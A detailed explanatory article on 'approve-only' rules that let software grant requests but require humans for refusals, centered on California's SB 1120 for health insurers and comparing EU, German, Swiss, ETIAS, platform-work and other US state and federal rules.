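# Rules that let algorithms approve but never deny

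## How approve-only automation works, and California's 2024 law

An approve-only rule lets software grant a request by itself but leaves every refusal to a human. The request may be for a visa, welfare benefit, permit or medical treatment. The *operator* is the insurer, agency or company that runs the system and is responsible for its decisions. Approve-only rules exist in several countries and fields, and the best known is California's 2024 health insurance law, Senate Bill 1120 (SB 1120). Health insurance is a clear example of how these rules work because insurers check large numbers of requests against written criteria.

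### One request, from submission to decision

In a hypothetical case, a doctor in Sacramento wants an MRI scan of a patient's injured knee. The patient's insurer requires *prior authorization*, meaning it must approve the scan in advance. Insurers use this requirement to avoid paying for care they consider wasteful. The doctor's office sends the insurer the diagnosis, examination notes and a list of treatments the patient has already tried.

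Software then compares the request with the insurer's criteria for *medical necessity*, the clinical test of whether this patient's condition warrants a covered treatment. The software can be simple. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) is a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes). In interviews for the report, states and insurers most often described rules-based algorithms, which are chains of if-then statements. For example, the knee scan might qualify if the doctor suspects a ligament tear and six weeks of physical therapy brought no improvement.

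If every condition holds, the software issues an *automatic approval*, which means no human reviews the case before it is approved. MACPAC cites a vendor's figure of 29 seconds for the median approval time in some cases.

If a condition fails, the software refers the request to a human, the *reviewer*, instead of refusing it, and the request becomes a *referred case*. The condition may fail because the patient never had the therapy, or because the clinic described it in words that the software could not match. The software can only approve or refer, and a referral is not a finding that the patient fails the test. The reviewer may still approve the scan, ask the doctor for more documents, grant something less than the doctor wanted, or refuse. An *adverse decision* is a full or partial refusal, or a reduction or withdrawal of what someone requested or already holds. American health law calls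 this an "adverse determination".

Under this design, if the software approves a scan that did not meet the criteria (a *wrongful approval*), the mistake takes effect at once and may go unnoticed. If the software fails to recognize that a scan met the criteria, the patient waits for a reviewer. This leads to a *wrongful denial*, the refusal of a request that met the criteria, only if the reviewer also gets the case wrong.

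An operator could instead have a human decide everything. Software might still sort the queue or summarize the notes, but a person would sign every approval and refusal, so easy requests would wait in line with hard ones. Or the operator could let software decide everything, including refusals, and let applicants appeal to a human. That arrangement depends on people's willingness to appeal. According to *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (West Hawaii Today, 2025), Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, cited national figures showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of them. These figures cover all denied claims, however the insurer decided them, so they don't measure what software does. But they suggest that a human would review very few refusals if review required an appeal.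 Under an approve-only rule, a human reviews the request before it can be refused, without the patient having to ask.

### What SB 1120 requires

Before SB 1120 addressed software, California already treated approval and refusal differently when people made the decisions. Under the older parts of the statute, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. The provision on approvals mentions only "health plan personnel" and contract reviewers, and it requires no license.

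The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) amends two parallel statutes. One governs health care service plans, the managed-care insurers that the Department of Managed Health Care licenses. The other governs disability insurers, which here means companies that cover hospital, medical or surgical expenses under the supervision of the Department of Insurance. Both statutes also apply to contractors and medical groups that review requests for an insurer, so an insurer cannot avoid the duties by buying the software as a service. For managed-care plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, the new provisions apply only once the state has the necessary federal approvals.

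The law's central provision says that an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used to review requests "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds that rest wholly or partly on medical necessity. The legislature defined artificial intelligence, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) pointed out that the legislature did not define "other software tool", but the word "algorithm" already covers the if-then chains that insurers mostly use. The limit to medical necessity matters more than this gap, because refusals on other grounds, such as incomplete paperwork, fall outside the ban.

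The law also specifies what information software must use in the reviews it may still do. The tool must consider the patient's own clinical history, the individual circumstances described by the requesting provider, and other relevant material in the patient's record. It may not base its decision solely on a group dataset. For example, an insurer could not let a tool conclude that a patient should leave a nursing facility on day 17 merely because similar patients usually do.

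The tool must also not discriminate unlawfully or replace health care providers' decision-making. Insurers must let state inspectors examine it, describe its use and oversight in their written policies, and periodically review and revise its performance. The tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. This standard is vague, and so broad that a mistaken referral might breach it if it delayed an urgent scan. Reed Smith (2024), another law firm, called the statute as a whole "both prescriptive and vague".

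Deadlines that predate SB 1120 limit how long a referred case can wait. The insurer must ordinarily decide within five business days of receiving the information it reasonably needs, and within 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it approves, it need only specify the service, but if it refuses, it must explain its reasons and the criteria it used, and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A refusal by software alone could not meet that last requirement because there would be no professional to name.

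Either regulator may impose administrative penalties for each failure to comply, though the amended sections set no amounts. A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime. The Department of Managed Health Care must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of plans.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on September 28, 2024, according to the chaptered version, the California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2024). Its requirements took effect on January 1, 2025. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024), a letter to every plan it licenses, gave the plans until March 21, 2025 to report whether they or their contractors used such tools, and in what capacity. The federal approvals for Medi-Cal had not yet arrived, and the letter says that Medi-Cal plans "will be required" to demonstrate compliance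 until they do. The statute indicates the opposite, so the letter is most likely missing a "not".

### Why the legislature passed it

The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill under the name "Physicians Make Decisions Act". Both the association and Becker focused on refusals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) reproduces a statement in which Becker warned that wrongful denials based on algorithms could lead to serious illness and even death, and argued that trained medical professionals "need to have the final say". The committee's staff pointed to a class action that accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitation for elderly patients. They also warned more generally that a model can learn a correlation that is accurate in the data but dangerous to act on. In one hospital's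 records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them extra care. A model trained on those records recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients.

The California Hospital Association (2024) supported the bill on behalf of more than 400 hospitals and health systems. It complained that insurers relied too much on automated processing, and argued that slow authorizations kept patients in hospital when they could have moved to rehabilitation or care at home.

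None of this measured how often software had caused a wrongful denial. The lawsuit was an allegation, and the hospitals were describing prior authorization in general. Two years later, MACPAC reported that there was still no study comparing rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation. The legislature acted on a plausible risk with little dissent, and the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0.

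Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, although a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, claimed that it had no opposition. The associations' letter, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, objected to a clause that would have required the reviewer to share the requesting doctor's specialty or a similar one. The enacted text contains no such clause. On automation, the associations wrote that insurers did not use their tools "in isolation" to make these decisions anyway.

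### Does the law permit automatic approval?

The text of SB 1120 leaves unclear whether software may approve care without a clinician, though commentators often describe the law as letting software approve but not deny. One sentence bans adverse acts by software and does not restrict approvals. The next, here called the clinician clause, provides that a "determination of medical necessity shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another competent licensed professional, who must review the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. This clause may cover approvals too. When an insurer approves a knee scan because it meets the criteria, it has arguably determined that the scan is medically necessary, and a clinician would then have to make that decision.

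Several lawyers read the clause this strictly. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *USA*, a survey of California health law, write that a clinician must review and decide any determination of medical necessity, including an approval. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, also conclude that AI tools may not make medical-necessity determinations at all, though they do not discuss approvals separately. If they are right, California's law, the most famous approve-only rule, actually requires a human to make every decision, at least where medical necessity is in question.

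The drafting history offers some support to both sides. As introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2024) would have required a physician to supervise AI tools that inform decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" requests, so it covered approvals. In July the Assembly privacy committee considered a version that reserved only "a denial, delay, or modification" to clinicians, which left approvals out. By the end of August the legislature had replaced that wording with the present two sentences. A court that looks for meaning in changes of wording could infer that the legislature deliberately replaced the narrow phrase with a broader one.

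The bill's backers did not describe it consistently either. In the committee's analysis, the medical association said a provider would have final approval of "any" review decision that AI makes or assists. Senator Josh Becker's office mentioned only denials, delays and modifications.

Even so, the structure of the statute supports the permissive reading. The clinician clause refers back to the older provision on who may decide, which covers only denials and modifications. The strict reading would also make the ban nearly redundant, because if only clinicians could decide medical necessity either way, the legislature would hardly have needed to forbid software from denying care on that ground. Another paragraph regulates the data on which a tool "bases its determination", which is an odd phrase if a tool may make no determinations. A defender of the strict reading can answer that the phrase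 covers recommendations and that statutes are often redundant, but it is harder to explain why an insurer's unlicensed clerk could approve the knee scan while software applying the same checklist could not.

An insurer has no general duty to require prior authorization. If it dropped the requirement for knee scans, nobody would make a determination about them. An automatic approval gives a patient who fits the checklist much the same result. It would be strange for a law aimed at wrongful denials to let the insurer drop the requirement but forbid it to approve scans automatically after a few questions.

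The two regulators have dealt with the clause differently. The California Department of Managed Health Care restated it for plans as requiring clinicians to make "denials, delays and/or modifications of medical necessity determinations", and asked plans to affirm the duty in the same terms. The wording does not mention approvals. Molina Healthcare of California's *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024), a notice from the insurer to its doctors, had already described the law in the same narrow way.

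The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) does not provide this help. It repeats both sentences of the law almost word for word, then deals mainly with federal rules against discrimination and does not mention automatic approval.

The law does not expressly permit automatic approval, but the better reading is that it does not forbid it either. A health care service plan can rely on its regulator's wording, though that wording comes from a letter to plans, which has less authority than a regulation or a court ruling. A company regulated by the Department of Insurance can rely only on the statute. The risk is probably small for both, because a patient who gets the scan has no reason to complain. An insurer that wanted certainty would need a clinician to review every approval, and would lose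 much of the speed that made automation attractive.

### How common the design is

Insurers and state agencies outside California seem to have settled on the same division of labor, often without a law that required it. All the states and managed-care plans that MACPAC interviewed used automation somewhere in prior authorization, more often for imaging, medical equipment, dental care and drugs than for other services. Many of these uses decide nothing: a tool may make a faxed request searchable or send a prescription request to a pharmacist. Only some of those interviewed let software make the decision itself. These consistently told the commission that their tools approve requests or refer them to a clinician, and never issue an adverse decision on clinical grounds. (One state did report automatic denials for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form.)

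MACPAC's review of published sources also indicated that most health plans do not let automated systems issue adverse decisions. The commission recommended that the federal government explicitly tell Medicaid managed-care plans that automation tools alone may not make adverse determinations. It expected most plans to change little because they already worked that way.

The operators mostly cited efficiency, since software clears the simple requests and leaves reviewers more time for the complicated ones. One managed-care representative warned that without further automation, plans might struggle to meet their deadlines. Federal rules phasing in during 2026 and 2027 shorten the deadline for ordinary requests in Medicaid managed care from 14 days to 7. Operators can save time at the least risk by automating approvals, because an automatic approval rarely leads to an appeal or a lawsuit.

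These accounts may not be reliable, because they come from the organizations that run the systems. The interviews took place after the practice had already drawn lawsuits and new state laws, and an insurer whose software did refuse patients would have had little reason to say so. One patient advocate told the commission about a state whose algorithm contained a coding error that led to denials of care for large numbers of people. The report does not explain whether that software refused the requests itself or led human reviewers to refuse them.

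No federal rule requires states to ask Medicaid plans whether or how they automate prior authorization, and none of the states MACPAC interviewed reported routinely using their existing powers to ask. Several said they would probably notice automation only if a plan's approval and denial figures changed sharply.

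## Laws that let machines grant but not refuse

The idea behind SB 1120 appeared as early as 1992, when the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a rule that would let lenders approve loans by computer but require them to take more care before refusing one. European and American legislators have since written the same asymmetry into law in several ways. Some restricted automated decisions in general but exempted favorable ones. Others left most automation unrestricted but required a human to make certain adverse decisions, such as denying treatment or closing an account.

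### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

The oldest European rule on automated decisions, in France's data protection act of 1978, barred any government or private decision that appraised human conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. On its face, the rule applied to an employer who hired someone because of such a profile as well as to one who rejected them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the later EU provisions to this act.

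The Commission took the same approach in 1990, when it first proposed a data protection directive (a law that each member state must put into its own legislation). Its revised proposal of 1992 narrowed this to a right against automated decisions "adversely affecting" people. The Commission explained the change using credit scoring. A lender could grant a loan on the score alone, but if the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. American insurers now use nearly the same approve-or-refer design for prior authorization.

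The EU dropped the word "adversely" from the directive it adopted in 1995. Article 15(1) gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Read on its own, this covers automated approvals as well as refusals.

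Article 15(2)(a) restored much of the asymmetry. Software could decide alone on entering into or performing a contract, provided the person's request "has been satisfied", according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, an online legal library. Otherwise the operator needed "suitable measures" to protect the person, such as letting him put his point of view. A bank's software could therefore grant a loan without such measures, and could refuse one if the bank let the applicant respond. Bygrave presumed that the applicant had to get this chance before the final decision, and that whoever was responsible for the decision had to take the response into account. The directive thus allowed automated refusals under conditions, whereas SB 1120 forbids them.

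The exemption covered only contracts. Software alone could decide on something like a welfare benefit only if a member state had passed a law that authorized this and contained its own safeguards.

Bygrave thought the deletion of "adversely" might show an intention to cover favorable decisions too. He still found it "extremely doubtful" that the right applied to a decision with purely beneficial effects, partly because of the exemption for satisfied requests. But he criticized that exemption for assuming that people who get what they asked for have no reason to complain. A bank's software might offer an applicant a loan but ignore details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger one on better terms. An employer might hire a man solely on a psychometric test that failed to show he was qualified for a better job. The exemption would apply in both cases because each request was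 satisfied.

The Commission's stated reasons may explain why the drafters wavered, because they apply to approvals as well as refusals. In 1990 it wanted people to be able to influence important decisions about themselves, which a favorable answer from a computer does not let them do. In 1992 it added that human decision-makers might give too much weight to a result that looked objective. The lending example rests on the more practical point that an applicant who gets the loan usually has little to object to.

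### Germany and Switzerland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and left out the exemption for satisfied requests. Under Article 22, software may make a significant decision alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. These conditions apply to both approvals and denials. Since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 2023, even a credit score can count as a decision.

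Germany restored the exemption for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, translated in DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, lifts the Article 22 right when an insurer decides on services under an insurance contract and "the request of the data subject was fulfilled". Suppose a driver damages another person's car, and the owner claims from the driver's insurer. The owner has no contract with that insurer, so the GDPR's contract exception is of little help, but section 37 allows the insurer's software to pay the claim in full. The insurer may also use health data for these decisions.

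Section 37 also allows some automated refusals. If binding rules, such as a fee schedule, fix what an insurer pays for a treatment, its software may apply them and pay less than the person claimed. By the time it announces the reduction, the insurer must tell the person that they can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. German law therefore doesn't require a human to take part in these refusals unless the patient asks.

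Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a clause similar to the 1995 one. Article 21 of its revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since September 2023, requires operators to tell people about decisions made by software alone that have legal consequences or considerable adverse effects. On request, the operator must let the person state their view and have a human review the decision. These duties do not apply if the decision is directly connected with a contract and grants the person's request. The Swiss act does not forbid automated refusals either, so an applicant rejected by software gets a human review only by asking for it.

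### Travel authorizations and jobs

The EU's 2018 regulation on ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, comes much closer to an approve-only rule. Under ETIAS, visitors who don't need a visa for short stays in most of Europe, such as Americans, will have to get an authorization online before they travel. Software compares each application with European and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no matches, or "hits", it issues the authorization automatically.

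If the software finds a hit, staff in a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether the record concerns this applicant. If it concerns someone else, they delete the hit and the software issues the authorization. If it does concern the applicant, or if doubt remains, the application goes to officials in a member state, who grant or refuse it. The regulation forbids these officials from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and requires them to assess the applicant individually.

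However, officials must refuse an applicant if the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, lists the applicant as banned from entry or the passport as stolen. In these cases, they only confirm a fact and have no discretion. An automatic approval is also less final than in health insurance, because border guards can still turn the traveler away on arrival.

After several postponements, the EU scheduled the launch of ETIAS for the last quarter of 2026, so in early October 2026 the design had little or no operating record. (Canada already uses software to find some visitor visa applicants eligible, while leaving refusals to officers.)

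The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The worker already has an account rather than applying for one, so the rule distinguishes leaving it open from taking it away. The directive has no matching rule for favorable decisions such as restoring an account, although its general duties of human oversight still apply. Because Article 10(5) covers suspensions, a platform that suspects a driver of fraud at night needs someone on duty to decide whether to suspend the account. Its software cannot lock the driver out, even until morning. The article does not mention refusals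 to pay for a job, so a human has to make that decision only if it counts as equivalent harm. In either case, the platform must explain the refusal in writing and review it if the worker asks.

California's legislature passed a comparable bill for employees in 2026. SB 947 would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and would be the first such law in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. If a system was the primary evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report his office posted on his website. Workers could find out whether an employer had used AI against them and ask to see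 the data behind the decision.

Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in 2025 because he considered its notice requirements too burdensome. The Assembly passed the new bill 53 to 14 and the Senate passed it 28 to 10, and in September 2026 it was awaiting his decision, according to the California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). If he approves it, it will apply from July 1, 2027.

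Article 10(5) of the European text requires a human to make the decision but does not specify how they must reach it. California's SB 947 would also require a human to make the final decision, and the word "corroborate" suggests that they would need some evidence besides the system's output. A manager who merely signed off on a dismissal recommended by software might comply with Article 10(5) but violate SB 947.

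### How American states word the rule for insurers

Outside California, the states have focused on health insurance, where insurers already use software mainly for approvals. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey that 93 companies in 16 states answered. Among companies that sold individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12 percent to deny them. The 12 percent figure casts doubt on insurers' statement to MACPAC that their tools never refuse care on clinical grounds, but it does not disprove it, because the figure includes companies that are only exploring such tools, and a tool for "denying" requests may leave the decision to a clinician.

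Several legislatures have adopted a "sole basis" formula. Under Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), an AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This wording alone does not specify who must decide. If software recommends refusing a knee scan and an employee adds one reason of her own, the algorithm is arguably no longer the sole basis. Another section of the bill closes most of this gap by requiring a physician to make every adverse decision on prior authorization. If the person who requested the care is not a physician, a *clinical peer* (a provider in the same or a similar specialty that typically manages the condition) may decide instead.

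Nebraska also favors approval when nobody decides at all. If the insurer misses its deadline, which is 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others, the law treats the care as authorized. This is a *deemed approval*. (From 2028 the urgent deadline falls to 48 hours.)

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* uses the same formula but expressly permits AI to carry out the initial review. It also covers "downgrades", which include moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue, so an insurer cannot rely on AI alone to downgrade a request when medical necessity is at issue. The AI provision took effect on July 1, 2026. For requests made from January 1, 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor must make each denial or downgrade and sign the reasons for it. Before then, the act prohibits reliance on AI alone but does not specify which human must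 decide.

Arizona reached a similar result without mentioning AI. The version of the bill that its House passed would have banned using AI to deny claims or prior authorizations on medical grounds. The final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". That source could be a neural network, a chain of if-then statements or a nurse, so nobody needs to argue about what counts as AI. However, the act does not require insurers to disclose their software or open it to inspection. Utah has adopted the same rule, effective in 2027, and added a duty to disclose AI use, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

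The broadest ban is Texas Senate Bill 815 (2025). It bars an insurer's reviewing body from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The act defines such a system as an algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make, suggest or recommend determinations. On a strict reading, a physician who follows the software's recommendation to refuse a scan has let the software make part of the determination. An insurer could answer that the physician makes the whole determination, however much advice she receives. The words "or partly" favor the strict reading, since they would otherwise add little. To be safe, an insurer would have its software either approve a request or pass it on without a recommendation.

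The Texas act does not prohibit automatic approval. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes it as allowing insurers to use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, but this overstates the restriction. The act's ban covers only adverse determinations, and it exempts those two functions.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets software "participate in decision-making processes" but bars it from issuing an adverse determination until a human has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participates. Read literally, the act lets the software send the refusal itself after that review. The software may not supersede the peer's judgment, but the act does not expressly require the peer to make or sign the decision. An earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, used the "sole basis" wording. The final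 wording is more demanding because it requires a review before the patient hears of a refusal.

The table shows what starts the process under each law, which automatic acts the law allows, and where a human must be involved.

| Law | Trigger | Automatic act left open | Human act required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 directive, Art. 15(2)(a) | Request to enter into or perform a contract | Satisfying the request | None outright, but a refusal needs safeguards |
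| German act, section 37 | Claim for services under an insurance contract | Paying in full, or paying less under binding treatment rates | Intervention in a reduced payment, if the person asks |
| ETIAS regulation | Application for a travel authorization | Issuing it if there is no hit | Any refusal |
| Platform Work Directive | Decision about a worker's account or contract | Leaving the account open | Restriction, suspension or termination |
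| Nebraska; Iowa from 2027 | Prior authorization request | Approval | Denial by a physician or clinical peer |
| Arizona | Claim or prior authorization request | Approval | Individual review of each denial by the medical director |
| Texas | Review of medical necessity | Approval | The whole of an adverse determination |
| Georgia from 2027 | Review of medical necessity | Approval, and part of the work on a refusal | Review with a clinical peer before any refusal |

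### How many states have such laws

Counts of state laws differ because they include different kinds of law. MACPAC found that seven states had regulated automation in prior authorization by December 2025. Six of them (Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas) required a human to review every adverse decision, while Indiana only required insurers to publish their requirements and their approval and denial figures. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a trade publisher's overview, lists seven states that passed laws in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. It also mentions an earlier Connecticut law that MACPAC did not count.

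Together the two lists name 14 states. At least 11 require a human to make refusals based on medical necessity or to review them first: MACPAC's six plus Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027.

According to RISE Health, all seven laws of 2026 bar an algorithm from making the final decision to refuse, but its summary of the Alabama law mentions no such rule. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* regulates insurers that use AI "to make determinations of medical necessity" and specifies what those determinations must be based on, which suggests that software may make them. The new Illinois law requires human review whenever an insurer replaces the billing code on a doctor's claim with a cheaper one, a practice called *downcoding*. Indiana added a weaker rule in 2026 that bars insurers from downcoding based solely on AI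 without a health professional's review.

Washington's law requires insurers to report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI aided, and these reports may eventually show how much software contributes to refusals. More states may follow. Bills were still pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma in July 2026, though similar bills had failed in New Hampshire and Louisiana.

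### Federal rules and the effort to override the states

Many Americans fall outside these state laws. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that most workers with employer insurance belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. A federal statute exempts these plans from most state insurance law. The statute requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but no federal guidance explains what this means for AI. The Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The case settled, with compensation for patients, so no court ruled on whether an automated denial can meet the "full and fair" requirement.

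Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance, require a health professional with relevant expertise to review refusals based on medical necessity. Guidance from 2024 allows plans to use software to assist with decisions, but they may not deny coverage based solely on a prediction and must consider the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. Plans also may not use AI to change their coverage criteria over time. In 2025 the agency that runs Medicare declined to adopt further proposed safeguards on AI.

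Medicaid's managed-care rules already require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service or to authorize less than the doctor requested, but they set no such requirement for full approvals. The rules do not mention automation, and MACPAC considered the word "individual" too weak a basis for a ban on automated refusals. The guidance it recommended in June 2026 would state the ban explicitly and require a qualified human to authorize even refusals that software had only proposed. The commission added that the guidance could confirm that software may approve requests, which would answer for Medicaid plans the question that SB 1120 leaves open.

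MACPAC also recommended a new regulation for the part of Medicaid in which states pay doctors directly, because no federal rule there requires an expert to make refusals. Its two other proposals are for the federal government to show states how to use their existing powers to monitor automation, and for states to require plans, in their contracts, to disclose it. The proposals are not binding, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that those for federal action would not affect direct federal spending on Medicaid.

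The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025 congressional Republicans failed to pass a ten-year ban on such regulation. That December the president signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In its 2026 legislative framework, the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while sparing general laws that protect consumers or prevent fraud. KFF considered it an open question whether the federal government could override state protections for patients in this field.

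If Congress did pass such a law, which state rules survive could depend on their wording. Texas's ban would be an obvious target because it regulates automated systems directly. Arizona's act regulates what a medical director must do before refusing care, so it would be hard to describe as an AI law. Nebraska and Iowa might lose their "sole basis" clauses but keep the sections that require a physician or clinical peer to make each denial. Insurers in those states could then use AI more freely to prepare denials.

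## What counts as a denial

An approve-only rule restricts the use of software only for acts that the law treats as denials. A flat "no" is easy to recognize, but American laws differ on whether an insurer also issues a denial when it approves six days of treatment after the doctor asked for ten, pays part of a bill, or returns a form because a box is empty.

Under California's SB 1120, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The Texas Legislature defined an adverse determination as a finding that services "are not medically necessary or appropriate or are experimental or investigational".

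Medicaid's managed-care rules require a human expert to make refusals, including, as MACPAC quotes the rules, decisions to authorize less than the doctor asked for in "amount, duration, or scope". The rules also define an "adverse benefit determination", which entitles the patient to a written notice and an appeal. This definition, in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), covers more decisions than the human-expert requirement, so a patient can sometimes appeal a refusal that no human had to make.

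| Act | SB 1120 bars software from it | Texas bars software from it | Medicaid plans need a human for it | Medicaid patients can appeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving less than requested | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Paying at a lower code | Only if medical necessity is at issue | Only if medical necessity is at issue | No | Yes |
| Asking for more documents | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Leaving a request undecided | Probably | No | Unclear | Yes, after the deadline |
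| Rejecting a request as incomplete | Usually not | No | Yes, read literally | Yes, but not for defective payment claims |
| Rejecting a request as not covered | No | Only if the ground is that it is experimental | Yes, read literally | Yes |

### Less than the doctor asked for

If a doctor requests ten days of inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient and the insurer's software approves six, it has refused four. California's word "modify" covers this partial refusal, and so does Medicaid's phrase "limited authorization". The Medicaid phrase also covers the type, level and setting of care, so moving the patient to a cheaper facility would count as well.

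The Texas definition doesn't mention partial approvals. Software that approves six of ten requested days has in effect found the other four unnecessary. An insurer could answer that it made no finding about those four and would consider them later, but that answer is weak if the doctor has to file a new request to get them.

A cheaper substitute raises the same problem even when it works equally well, because whether the two are equivalent is a clinical question. That changes if the doctor agrees to the substitute and amends the request, since the software then approves exactly what the doctor asked for. But a doctor who can get six days approved now, or wait a week for a decision on ten, may agree only to avoid the wait.

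### Paying at a lower code

Doctors bill insurers under standard codes, and a long or complex visit has a higher-paying code than a simple one. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) treats a cut in payment as downcoding whether the insurer substitutes a lower-paying code or keeps the code and pays less for it. The patient has already had the treatment when the insurer makes the cut. The medical practice absorbs the loss, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026).

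Downcoding is a partial refusal of the doctor's claim, and laws written to protect patients' access to care fit it poorly. SB 1120 applies to reviews after treatment, but it bars software from modifying "health care services", and an insurer that pays less for a visit has not changed the visit. The Texas act also covers services already provided, but only if the insurer finds them unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. Medicaid, however, treats a partial denial of payment as an adverse determination. According to guidance from the State of Oregon, the federal agency in charge rejected the view that patients are entitled to a notice only when they owe the money themselves.

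Since July 1, 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from using software alone to downcode claims, but only when the grounds are medical necessity. An insurer can comply by having someone review the patient's medical record. The act requires only that this reviewer be "an employee or contractor of the insurer", so a billing clerk would qualify, although RISE Health describes the reviewer as a health care professional. The insurer must also give the specific reason for the change, show the original and revised codes, and allow at least 180 days for an appeal. Doctors, in turn, may not use an automated tool to submit a claim that no person has reviewed.

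The act's limit applies only to decisions about medical necessity. Many disputes over codes are about how complex a visit was, and both sides may agree that the patient needed it. An insurer could argue that its software may settle these disputes on its own. Other sections of the act would still apply, including a ban on downcoding based solely on the diagnosis code. The act also excludes Medicaid. The Illinois law, which takes effect in 2028, is not limited to medical necessity.

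### Requests for documents, and silence

In the knee scan example, if the clinic's file doesn't mention physical therapy, the software might ask for the therapy notes. Nobody has refused the scan, but the patient has to wait for it.

The California Legislature did not define "delay". If every pause counted as a delay, software could not refer a case to a reviewer, because the referral takes time. The statute allows insurers to request information that is reasonably necessary, and the ordinary five-day deadline starts only when that information arrives. If missing information prevents a decision in time, the insurer must tell the doctor and patient in writing what is missing and when it expects to decide. A sensible reading is that software may promptly ask for a document that the criteria require, but may not put a request for care on hold because the care looks unnecessary.

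A human may put a request on hold, and that person perhaps need not be a clinician. The older provision on who may refuse care mentions denials and modifications but not delays. However, any notice of a delay must name the health professional responsible for it.

The Texas ban does not cover requests for documents or unanswered files, because neither is a determination. An insurer's software could therefore ask for one document after another without making an adverse determination.

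Under Medicaid rules, if a plan doesn't decide by its deadline, the failure to decide "constitutes a denial" on that date and the patient can appeal. A plan that extends its deadline must explain why, and the patient can file a complaint. The rules for plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid, reproduced by FindLaw, treat missed deadlines the same way. Another Medicaid regulation in the eCFR gives people a hearing if a state has not acted promptly on their claim. A plan's failure to provide a service on time also counts as an adverse determination, so a patient can appeal if the plan approves care but never provides it.

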